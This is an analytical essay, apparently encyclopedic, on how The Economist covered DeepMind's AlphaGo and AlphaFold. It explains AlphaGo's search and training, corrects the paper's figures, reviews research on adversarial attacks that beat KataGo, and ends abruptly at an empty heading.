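# The Economist's coverage of AlphaGo and AlphaFold

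## The Economist, DeepMind and the articles in question

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are artificial-intelligence (AI) programs from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In November 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells, with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement. The Economist, a British weekly, covered both programs, from a short item in January 2016 to an editorial called "Proteinotopia" in July 2021. Its journalists had to explain each result to general readers, usually within days. They also had to say whether it was a step toward a machine with the breadth of a human mind, a very good tool for one kind of problem, or both, as DeepMind's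 founders hoped.

### Unsigned articles

James Wilson founded The Economist in 1843 as a Saturday paper. It still calls itself a newspaper, although it has long looked like a magazine, and its print articles carry almost no bylines. In a published account of its practices, The Economist traces this custom to Wilson's day, when anonymity helped a small staff look bigger. Wilson wrote nearly all of the first few issues alone, in the first-person plural. Today anonymity lets a large staff write in one voice. Journalists often work on articles together, editors rewrite some of them heavily, and the paper credits much of the result to its "hive mind". Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, still found no bylines and a single voice, even as the company was spending millions of pounds on a video series to make its journalists recognisable.

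A leader is an editorial, an article in which the publication argues for its own view. The Economist's journalists debate the leaders each week in meetings open to all the editorial staff. News reports go into sections for regions, such as Asia, or subjects, such as Science and technology. These reports can also contain opinion, since The Economist describes its stories as a blend of news and analysis that includes its own perspective.

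The Economist's articles have no bylines, so readers have to rely on attributions within the text to tell whose opinion is whose. An unattributed judgement in a leader is The Economist's official opinion. One in a Science and technology report is also in the paper's voice, but it has less standing because a journalist wrote it and editors let it through, probably without debate among the staff as a whole. Where the writer adds "he reckons", the opinion belongs to the person named.

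*Showdown* (2016), The Economist's report from the middle of the match against Lee, attributes to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and boss, the estimate that general-purpose machine intelligence is a long way off. A few lines later in the same paragraph, it states without attribution that such programs lack goals and are as unaware of existing as a word processor is. Hassabis may have said that too, but as printed it is The Economist's own claim, and quoting it as DeepMind's view would go beyond the text.

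Because the articles are anonymous, it is also worth looking at whom they quote. The first, *Computer says Go* (2016), which also circulated as *Beating a Go champion* (2016), cites only Hassabis, who co-wrote the scientific paper it covered. *Showdown* also quotes Miles Brundage, an AI researcher then at Arizona State University, who pointed out how much AlphaGo owed to powerful hardware. The December 2020 report on AlphaFold, headlined "The shapes of things to come" in print and *AI may have the answer to one of biology’s biggest challenges* online, quotes three scientists from outside DeepMind. One of them, Ken Dill of Stony Brook University, questioned how much a static picture of a protein can explain. The AlphaFold report is therefore better sourced than the first AlphaGo article.

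According to The Economist, a research department checks every article before publication, and the paper corrects serious errors openly. But a correction at the foot of *Showdown* introduced an error. It said that 10¹⁷⁰ is the number of possible Go games, not the number of possible positions on the board, as the article had first stated. The first version was right. A Go board has 361 intersections, each empty, black or white, which makes 3³⁶¹ or roughly 10¹⁷² arrangements, and about one in a hundred of these is legal. There are far more possible games. On the article's own figure of about 250 legal moves per turn, the first 100 turns alone could go in 250¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10²⁴⁰. By December 2020 The Economist was again giving 10¹⁷⁰ as the number of legal arrangements of stones.

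### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few people in technology took much interest in AI. Hassabis had programmed AI for games, studied computer science at Cambridge and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, on memory and imagination. Google bought the company in 2014, for $400m according to The Economist.

In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis described the company's mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". On that wording, intelligence is a means to knowledge. Partnership on AI's company profile, *DeepMind*, describes the means more concretely as programs that can learn to solve any complex problem without being taught how.

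DeepMind started with games because they make good tests. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play it millions of times. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) recommended games as a testing ground for flexible algorithms that tackle problems in humanlike ways. When AlphaFold 2 arrived, MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported that Hassabis had always regarded the game victories as stepping stones toward AI that helps people understand the world.

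In "A game-changing result", its report on the end of the match in March 2016, The Economist (2016) wrote that DeepMind hoped to apply the technology in medicine and scientific research. This record from more than four years before AlphaFold 2 is useful because founders tend to remember their plans as tidier than they were.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a later interview, Hassabis says he looks for problems with a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which combinations are plausible, and a definite quantity to maximise or minimise. Go fits because it has some 10¹⁷⁰ positions, a program can generate any number of practice games, and the aim is to win. Protein shape fits as well. An average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, biologists had worked out around 150,000 real structures for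 a program to learn from, and a folded protein tends to settle where its free energy is low. This account is perhaps a bit too neat. It dates from 2026, and the interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google, so it is better evidence of how Hassabis now explains the work than of how DeepMind chose it at the time.

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined the board of The Economist's parent company as a non-executive director in June 2019, and left DeepMind for a job at Google at the end of that year. The Economist still listed Suleyman as a director in October 2021, so Suleyman was on the board when the AlphaFold coverage of 2020 and 2021 came out. The December 2020 report does not mention this.

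How much it matters is debatable. The board manages the business, while separate trustees must approve the choice of editor, and the published rules on conflicts of interest cover journalists, not directors. The Economist had also written admiringly about AlphaGo in 2016, three years before the appointment, so its tone did not obviously change. Still, it could easily have disclosed the connection in a sentence.

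### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with the breadth of human mental abilities. In 2016 The Economist called this "general artificial intelligence" and described it as the broad, fluid intelligence that a human being has. Hassabis requires an AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In the interview with Manyika, he suggested testing for it by training a system only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, was nowhere near either standard.

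Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks to extract patterns from large amounts of data. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them on, usually after a small further adjustment. To recognise a face, the network starts with the brightness of each pixel and ends with a score for each person it might be. During training, a procedure compares those scores with a target and adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to bring the next scores a little closer. Nobody has to describe facial features to the network. In March 2016 The Economist described the technique as extracting patterns "with a minimum of hand-holding", which is fair, although people still choose the data, the network and the target.

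The target can come from different places, and this is what separates supervised learning from reinforcement learning. Engineers can use deep learning with either.

In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. A program trained on thousands of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to label new ones. AlphaGo first trained this way. It received positions from human games and had to predict the move the human played next. The drawback is that people must supply the answers. In *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018), The Economist complained that human guidance is expensive and that engineers cannot reuse it for other lessons.

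In reinforcement learning, a program tries things without being given the right answers and receives rewards, such as a point for each game it wins. Training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. A beginner at noughts and crosses who learned only whether each game ended in a win would eventually notice that the centre square is a good place to start. DeepMind's 2015 program for 49 Atari video games worked this way. It received both the screen images and the score, and without the score it would have had no reward to learn from. Twice in March 2016, The Economist wrongly told readers that the program had only the screen to go on.

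AlphaGo learned both from human games and by playing against itself. Its October 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reported that after three days of this it had found strategies that human players had never discovered. The Economist's article on AlphaGo Zero was headlined "Going places".

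### Seven pieces, 2016 to 2021

The Economist's main pieces on the two programs appeared on these dates:

| Date | Headline | Where it ran | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2016 | Computer says Go | Science and technology | *Nature* publishes AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion |
| 12 March 2016 | Showdown | Science and technology | AlphaGo leads Lee Sedol 2–0 |
| 19 March 2016 | A game-changing result | Science and technology | AlphaGo wins the match 4–1 |
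| 21 October 2017 | Going places | Science and technology | AlphaGo Zero learns Go without human games |
| 5 December 2020 | The shapes of things to come | Science and technology | AlphaFold 2's results in CASP, a blind test of protein-structure prediction |
| 27 July 2021 | Protein power | *Babbage* podcast | DeepMind releases a large set of AlphaFold's predicted structures |
| 31 July 2021 | Proteinotopia | Leaders | The same release |

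"A game-changing result" is a news report, though its headline could pass for an editorial verdict. Sánchez (2016), in *Artificial intelligence and Go. A game-changing result*, catalogued it under 19 March with a web address in the Science and technology section. "Proteinotopia" is a leader. Its web address, given in the programme notes to CBS Eyes on the World's *The shape of things to come and the magic of protein prediction* (2021), includes the word "leaders" and the date.

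The table's dates for "Computer says Go", "Going places" and "The shapes of things to come" are inferred from the Saturday schedule. AlphaGo had beaten Fan in October 2015, but the result became public only with the *Nature* paper of 27 January 2016, as Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* reported. Readers were reposting The Economist's item by 31 January, and the only Saturday in between is the 30th. News of AlphaGo Zero came out on Wednesday 18 October 2017, and DeepMind presented the AlphaFold 2 results on Monday 30 November 2020. For both, the table gives the following Saturday.

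The Economist does name its journalists in audio and video. Kenneth Cukier hosted "Protein power", an episode of The Economist's *Babbage* (2021), which came out four days before the leader. A week after the leader, Oliver Morton of The Economist was a guest on CBS Eyes on the World, an American radio programme. The notes for that episode quote from "Proteinotopia". Morton may have written the leader, but his appearance is not enough to conclude that he did, given how the paper produces its leaders, and the opinions in it are The Economist's in any case.

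## The match against Lee Sedol, 2016

### The January item

The Economist's first article on AlphaGo had five short paragraphs. It reported the program's 5–0 win over Fan Hui and said that Lee Sedol would face AlphaGo in Seoul in March. The Economist called an AlphaGo win there "a distinct possibility". That was a bold forecast at the time, because Fan held the second of the nine professional ranks and Lee held the ninth. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for a program that could beat an elite professional.

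The Economist explained the program less well. It described one part of AlphaGo that suggests moves from general human tactics, "much as Deep Blue would", and another that picks likely winners after "memorising zillions of previous games". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, worked differently. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with chess knowledge that people had written into it. AlphaGo did not memorise games. Its networks had to evaluate positions, most of which had never occurred in any game.

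### "Showdown" and how AlphaGo chose a move

"Showdown" appeared on 12 March, when Lee was two games down. Lee had predicted a win by 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, and nearly all of the roughly 30 people in a Seoul Go parlour the day before the match had also expected the machine to lose. The Economist introduced Lee as the player generally considered the best in the world, which was a little out of date. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post of 11 March, put Lee fourth on the unofficial GoRatings list, and a week later The Economist called Lee only "one of the best human players".

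"Showdown" explains much better why Go is hard for computers. One reason is the number of possible moves. The other is the difficulty of judging who is winning. A chess program can roughly estimate this by adding up the value of the pieces, but a Go stone's value depends entirely on its position relative to other stones. AlphaGo used a neural network for each problem.

The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. DeepMind then improved it by reinforcement learning, in games against versions of itself. The value network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning. DeepMind trained it to predict the winner of games the policy network had played against itself.

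A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search joins the two. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line of play at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. (The second term also has a multiplier, set to 1 here.) Q favours moves that have worked well so far. The second term favours moves that the policy network considers promising, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

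AlphaGo then evaluated the new position in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, v. A cruder and much faster policy also played the game from there to the end, which is called a playout or rollout, and produced a result z, counted here as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The program mixed them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the playout counts. The search includes V in the average for each move that led to the position, and the next simulation begins.

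In a small example, λ = 0.5 and there are two candidate moves, A with P = 0.5 and B with P = 0.4. Neither has been tried, so Q and N are zero and A leads by 0.5 to 0.4. The first simulation goes through A. The value network gives 0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, so V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. A's total is now 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.35, which is below B's 0.4, so the second simulation goes through B. The value network gives 0.6 and the playout ends in a win, so V = 0.8 and B's total rises to 0.8 + 0.4/2 = 1.0. The third simulation will also go through B. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most. Here that may well be B, although the policy network rated A higher.

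The Economist described both networks and the idea of looking ahead, but left out the playouts. It said, correctly, that nobody can play every conceivable game to the end, and then that the value network judges the board several moves ahead instead. AlphaGo did both, playing a sample of games to the end and combining the results with the value network's judgments. "Showdown" also said that the value network compared positions with examples it had seen before, a milder form of January's mistake about memory. It said the policy network learned to imitate people by watching "millions of games", but at around 200 moves a game, its 30 million training positions would come from only about 150,000 games.

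A more important omission is that The Economist presented self-play as a quick way to generate more training data, without explaining that AlphaGo also learned from winning and losing. This allowed the program to become better than the people it had started by imitating.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, explain that early versions of the program used a fixed mix of playouts and the value network throughout the game. The team then let the mix vary and used an automatic method to search for the best settings. These gave the value network more weight in the opening and less near the end, when playouts are short and fairly accurate. The tuning shifted weight toward the value network from version to version, until DeepMind abandoned playouts. The description in "Showdown" is therefore incomplete for the program that played Lee and closer to AlphaGo Zero,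 which came out a year and a half later.

### Two figures in "Showdown"

"Showdown" also confused positions with games in its figures for draughts and chess, as it did in the mistaken correction about 10¹⁷⁰. It gave about 10²⁰ possible matches for draughts and 10⁴⁷ possible games for chess, but both are estimates of positions. Using the article's figure of 35 legal moves a turn, an 80-turn chess game could go in about 10¹²³ ways. The article's argument still holds, because no computer could work through any of the larger numbers of positions or games.

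The Economist's report that the machine playing Lee used 1,920 standard processors and 280 graphics chips is also doubtful. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, that the version that beat Lee ran across many machines on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. The version that beat Fan had used 176 graphics chips.

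The Economist's numbers probably came from DeepMind's January paper in *Nature*, since they match the largest set-up DeepMind had tested for it. Google did not reveal the TPUs until May 2016, so a fact-checker in March could hardly have caught the mistake.

"Showdown" quotes Miles Brundage's remark that AlphaGo owed part of its lead to more powerful hardware. Adding more of the same chips helped only a little. In DeepMind's tests at two seconds a move, going from 176 graphics chips to 280 added 28 points on the Elo rating scale, a lead that means winning about 54% of games. Chen and colleagues report that moving to TPUs made AlphaGo much stronger. But Silver and Hassabis had already reported that AlphaGo on a single machine won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs. Brundage was right that hardware mattered, though most of the lead over those programs must have come from the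 method.

### Apparent mistakes and move 78

AlphaGo won the third game, and with it the match, on the publication date of "Showdown". Lee won the fourth and lost the fifth. In its report on the result, The Economist highlighted moves that commentators had first called serious mistakes. As AlphaGo kept winning, the commentators had to concede that these might not have been mistakes at all. The Economist concluded that AlphaGo had been using valid strategies that people had overlooked.

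The Economist made AlphaGo's odd moves sound more uniformly inventive than they were. The description fits some of them, such as move 37 of the second game, which most professionals would not have considered. Hassabis (2024) picked it out as a novel and creative strategy in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides for a Nobel lecture. Other moves probably have a duller explanation, which The Economist did not mention. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Once ahead, a program like this gives points away for safety, which looks like a blunder to a commentator who is counting points. Move 167 of the second game looked like one.

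AlphaGo made its real mistakes in the fourth game. Lee played around the edges and let AlphaGo build in the centre, then broke in with a brilliant move, the 78th of the game. The Economist reported that AlphaGo had not predicted it and that the program's next dozen or so moves were simply bad.

The search formula shows how a program can miss a move like this. If the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.0001, the second term for that move starts at 0.0001, and nearly all the simulations go to other moves. If the opponent then plays it, the program has explored almost none of what could follow. That June, Aja Huang of DeepMind said that AlphaGo had been ahead until move 78 and that the team had since fixed the fault.

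The Economist also observed that AlphaGo's errors resembled those of weaker Go programs that use some of the same technology. This was a good observation, but readers could do little with it because The Economist had never explained that technology, tree search with playouts. Such programs often play badly when they are behind. They treat a loss by one point as no better than a loss by fifty, so when every sensible move probably loses, they may give the highest rating to a trick that works only if the opponent overlooks the obvious reply.

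### Could people still win?

The Economist made its first forecast while Lee could still, in theory, win the match. Even if he did, it wrote, humans were "unlikely to stay on top for long", because DeepMind would keep tweaking AlphaGo and the program would have more data to learn from.

This soon proved right. Silver and colleagues report that a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Most of those games were very fast, which favours a computer, but in May the program also won all three full-length games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

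Evidence also supported the reasons. Chen and colleagues found that tuning the search in two rounds of development before the Lee match raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. As for data, Okun reported from the Ke match that AlphaGo had trained entirely on games earlier versions had played against themselves, which David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said were now the best games available.

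The Economist based its second forecast on Lee's win in the fourth game. It suggested that "for a while at least" the best humans might be able to exploit the few remaining weaknesses of Go computers. By mid-2017 this looked too generous to humans. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a very strong program could have a weakness nobody had noticed.

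They attacked KataGo, a free Go program that learns by self-play and was the strongest publicly available. Their attacking program, or adversary, repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, and it used the results in its own search. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

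The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that computers use, which is closer to a technicality than to good Go. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded and captured it. It needed about 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. Its results against KataGo without the block were:

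| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more helped it, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before it lost the ring. The adversary had learned how to beat KataGo but very little else about Go, and it lost to human amateurs.

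People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the attack by hand against several other leading programs.

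The Economist was right that weaknesses would remain, but it thought they would be few, would be found by the world's best players, and would probably disappear soon. Professionals had used KataGo for years without exploiting this one, which a computer discovered. No one knows whether AlphaGo had the same flaw, because DeepMind retired it in 2017 without releasing it. However, Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, when the replica searched 800 positions a move.

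The flaw has been surprisingly hard to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. That stopped the original adversary, but a retrained one still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when it searched 65,536 positions a move. Another adversary exploited a new weakness. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board prevented KataGo from recapturing, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move.

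For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final KataGo could usually beat the attacks it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. Beating KataGo took more computing when it searched more positions, so the training had given it some protection.

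For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's standard network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. That might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The replacement, a vision transformer, can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it to professional strength, but it also lost to the ring attack. They now suspect self-play itself, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

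## From a board game to a general method, 2016 to 2019

### The argument in "Showdown"

After explaining how AlphaGo chose its moves, "Showdown" discussed for four paragraphs what the program might mean for general AI. The Economist first listed, in its own voice, many uses of deep learning, such as recognising faces, translating, choosing advertisements and finding subatomic particles in data from atom-smashers. It then reported Hassabis's view that deep learning was essential to building a general AI, with DeepMind's Atari program as the example.

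The connection between these two steps is weaker than it seems. Engineers could use deep learning for many jobs, but they generally trained a new network for each, and a network that recognised faces could not translate a sentence. In its Atari work, DeepMind likewise used one learning method for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each.

The Economist then wrote, again without attribution, that games are a convenient way to measure progress toward general intelligence, because board games vary in mathematical complexity and video games in difficulty. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Go has far more positions than chess, but playing it well does not take a wider range of abilities. Video games are a better measure, because a modern one requires a program to interpret a complicated picture and work toward less obvious goals. One of Hassabis's next targets was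 a machine that could learn any card game by watching videos of people playing it, which would have been a better measure still.

Hassabis thought that general-purpose machine intelligence was a long way off, and The Economist named transfer learning as a big missing piece. It described this as AI researchers' term for reasoning by analogy, but the term covers any case in which learning one task helps with another, as when a pianist picks up the organ quickly. AlphaGo could not apply its knowledge of Go to anything else.

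The Economist's unattributed remark that AlphaGo had no goals and no awareness conflates two questions. Whether it had goals depends on what "goal" means. In the ordinary sense it had one, because DeepMind trained it to win and it chose its moves accordingly, although it could not adopt another. Awareness is a separate question, since a machine might have broad, fluid intelligence without being aware of anything.

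Miles Brundage, the only expert from outside DeepMind in "Showdown", discussed how AlphaGo worked but not whether it was a step toward general AI. He noted that its code still contained one or two hand-crafted features that gave it direct hints. Even so, he thought its approach was much closer to how people play Go than Deep Blue's was to how people play chess.

The Economist therefore had no independent source on general AI. Its caution did not challenge DeepMind, which itself wrote in a review of its work in 2016 that it remained "a long way" from anything most people would call intelligence.

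### A decade at least

The Economist returned to the subject in a special report on AI in June 2016. One of its articles, which a blog reprinted as The Economist's *From Not Working To Neural Networking* (2016), explained the technology better. It mentioned the random sampling that "Showdown" had left out. It also correctly reported that the Atari program received the score as an input and played at human level or better in 29 of the 49 games, whereas "Showdown" had said that the program ended up doing much better than any human player.

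Hassabis also qualified the claim about deep learning, saying that AlphaGo was a hybrid because DeepMind believed it would need more than deep learning "to solve intelligence". Transfer learning was the next step. John Giannandrea, who then ran Google's search engine and its machine-intelligence research, gave an example of the problem. His four-year-old daughter had recognised a penny-farthing as a kind of bicycle without ever having seen one, which computers couldn't do.

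The Economist reported that even the most optimistic researchers thought human-level AGI would take another decade. Hassabis said DeepMind thought it knew the "dozen or so key things" needed to get close to it.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*, printed as "Going places", clearly explained what was new. The program started with only the rules of Go and a reward function, which gave it a point for a win and took one away for a loss. DeepMind had even removed the kind of hand-crafted hints Brundage had mentioned.

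The Economist wrote that AlphaGo Zero played against versions of itself and tried out new moves semi-randomly. It did not mention that DeepMind had built look-ahead search into the training. As Silver and colleagues explain, a single network produces both a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and counts how many go through each possible move. These counts, turned into proportions π, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

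(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula has a third term, which keeps the network's weights small.) The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second as its probabilities approach those from the search.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.4, but 1,200 of the search's 1,600 simulations go through it. The search then gives the move a probability of 0.75, and training raises the network's probability towards that figure. The next search starts from a better guess and usually produces an even better training target.

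This method needs a clear result and exact rules that let the program look ahead. The Economist was therefore too generous when it wrote that learning without human guidance allowed machines to be "let loose on problems that people do not understand how to solve". Hassabis claimed more narrowly that the approach could help with anything that amounts to an intelligent search through an enormous number of possibilities. His examples were working out how proteins fold, finding promising medicines and simulating chemical reactions. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which announced the program, also mentioned protein folding, but only as something that might benefit if similar techniques worked there.

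The Economist judged that learning without human hints was, on balance, a big advantage. DeepMind had some direct evidence for this. It trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. But the design had also improved since the match against Lee. In DeepMind's tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee, but only 327 above AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design and also used human data. Much of the improvement over the 2016 program probably came from the better network.

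The Economist also reported that AlphaGo Zero took much longer than DeepMind expected to learn about ladders, which are repeating diagonal patterns of stones. Human beginners soon learn to work out how a ladder will end. The Economist explained that the program was "not capable of extrapolation", which is too strong, since it had to evaluate new positions all the time. But it does seem to have lacked the beginner's shortcut of seeing a simple pattern and continuing it.

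### The Elo ratings

To show how strong AlphaGo Zero was, The Economist used Elo ratings. Under the usual formula, a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, this gives the weaker player a 24% chance of winning. The Economist printed 25%, probably because DeepMind's paper gives the stronger player's chance as 75%. Ke Jie's rating was 3,661, and The Economist put AlphaGo Zero's at more than 5,000. At exactly 5,000, the gap would be 1,339 points, and Ke would win about one game in 2,200. At the program's final rating of 5,185, he would win about one in 6,500.

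The Economist concluded that neither Ke nor any other human could, in practice, ever beat AlphaGo Zero. The Elo arithmetic supports this, but the ratings are less reliable than they look. AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs at five seconds a move, while Ke's came from games against people. The Elo formula works well for smaller gaps between programs. It predicts that AlphaGo Master would win 13 games in 100 against the final AlphaGo Zero, and Master won 11 in their 100-game match. But Elo also treats strength as a single number, and Kellin Pelrine's wins over KataGo show that this is a simplification.

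The Economist slightly undersold another result, the 100–0 win over the version that beat Lee. An earlier program with a smaller network and only three days of training played those games. But the article reported the win right after giving the rating of the program trained for 40 days, so readers would naturally assume that the 40-day program had played them.

"Going places" ended with an example of people learning from AlphaGo. After losing to it, Ke studied its moves and then won 22 games in a row against human opponents. That was unusual even for Ke, because the chance of winning any particular 22 games in a row against opponents rated 200 points lower is about one in 420. It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo's ideas were the reason.

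### An algorithm factory

The Economist's business coverage focused less on whether AlphaGo would lead to AGI. In December 2016, *Google's hippocampus* (2016) said DeepMind's main value to Alphabet was as an "algorithm factory". AlphaGo was useful for prestige, having put DeepMind on the cover of *Nature* for a second time. Owning DeepMind also kept talented researchers away from Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon.

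On this view Alphabet could profit even if DeepMind never built a human-level AI, because it could reuse the same algorithms on different problems. The Economist gave the example of a DeepMind program that cut the electricity needed to cool Google's data centres. It saw access to data as the main obstacle. Hospitals and factories might keep ownership of their data while Alphabet owned the software trained on it, but DeepMind would first have to persuade them to share it.

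*DeepMind and Google*, a much more sceptical article by Hal Hodson, appeared in 2019 in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine. It drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Some insiders thought DeepMind had exaggerated the data-centre savings, since Google had used algorithms for this long before. Hodson gave the saving as 40% of Google's energy bill, although the December 2016 article had referred only to cooling. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54m and lost £282m. That heavy loss doesn't refute the idea of an algorithm factory, because the factory's value might not show up in DeepMind's own accounts.

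Hodson called AlphaGo a "PR coup" that helped DeepMind keep its independence. But his main subject was who would control an AGI if DeepMind built one. According to one of his sources, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement before the 2014 sale that put any such technology under an ethics board. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. If the first source is right, both companies took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to write it into a contract two years before AlphaGo beat Lee.

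He also gave the clearest example in these articles of the lack of transfer learning. DeepMind's program had become superb at the Atari game Breakout, in which the player hits a ball with a sliding paddle. If the paddle were moved up even slightly, a person would hardly notice, but the program would fail and need thousands more rounds of training to recover.

Hodson's other objection was that real-world problems rarely come with a simple score to learn from. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told him they doubted that DeepMind could reach AGI this way. The objection is good, but AlphaGo was a poor example of it. Hodson wrote that much of the work on AlphaGo went into constructing a reward function, but Go's reward is just winning or losing. The hard part was estimating mid-game which was more likely.

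### Other readings of AlphaGo

The Economist's position was roughly in the middle of British and American commentary. On 9 March 2016, when Lee had lost only one game, The Guardian (2016) published an editorial denying that the defeat was a milestone toward computers that could do almost anything a human can. It compared the most powerful programs to shovels and nuclear submarines, whose usefulness does not make them more human. The Guardian worried more about who would own the programs, and expected them to increase inequality. Its test for true sentience was whether a program was frightened by knowing that it was mortal. This test is demanding, but it has little to do with how many human jobs a computer might learn to do.

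The neuroscientist Christof Koch was much more excited. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* described the match as a "decisive step" toward machines overtaking human intelligence. Koch found no genuinely new insights in AlphaGo's algorithms, and thought the important feature was its ability to improve by playing against itself. He suggested this ability might be central to any intelligent system.

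Koch also expected DeepMind to try versions that learned Go from scratch and versions that learned chess, and it did both within two years. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post, reported that AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Koch was more specific than The Economist about what self-play could do next, and his predictions about games were correct.

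*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compared newspapers, magazines, books, broadcasts and documentaries about Deep Blue and AlphaGo. It found that IBM and the media presented the 1997 match as a struggle between humanity and an obscure machine, while DeepMind and the media presented the 2016 match as something more like a fruitful partnership. The Economist used both framings. "Showdown" opened with a battle between artificial and naturally evolved intelligence, and "Going places" closed with DeepMind's hope that such machines would assist people rather than replace them. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening.

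Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, objects that much of the coverage still pitted man against machine, and that journalists relied on DeepMind's own publications to interpret the event. He studied more than 800 posts on a Go forum, along with newsletters from the American Go Association, and found players questioning DeepMind's account and building an alternative program, Leela Zero. The criticism about sources fits "Going places", which quotes nobody from outside DeepMind. The choice of sources can affect an article's tone. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found AI coverage in three leading American dailies generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

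Minocher notes that IBM had also promoted Deep Blue as a step toward other things, including new medicines. Koch wrote that Deep Blue's victory led to no practical application. Readers of "Going places" therefore had some reason to be wary when Hassabis moved from a board game to proteins and drugs.

### The forecast ten years later

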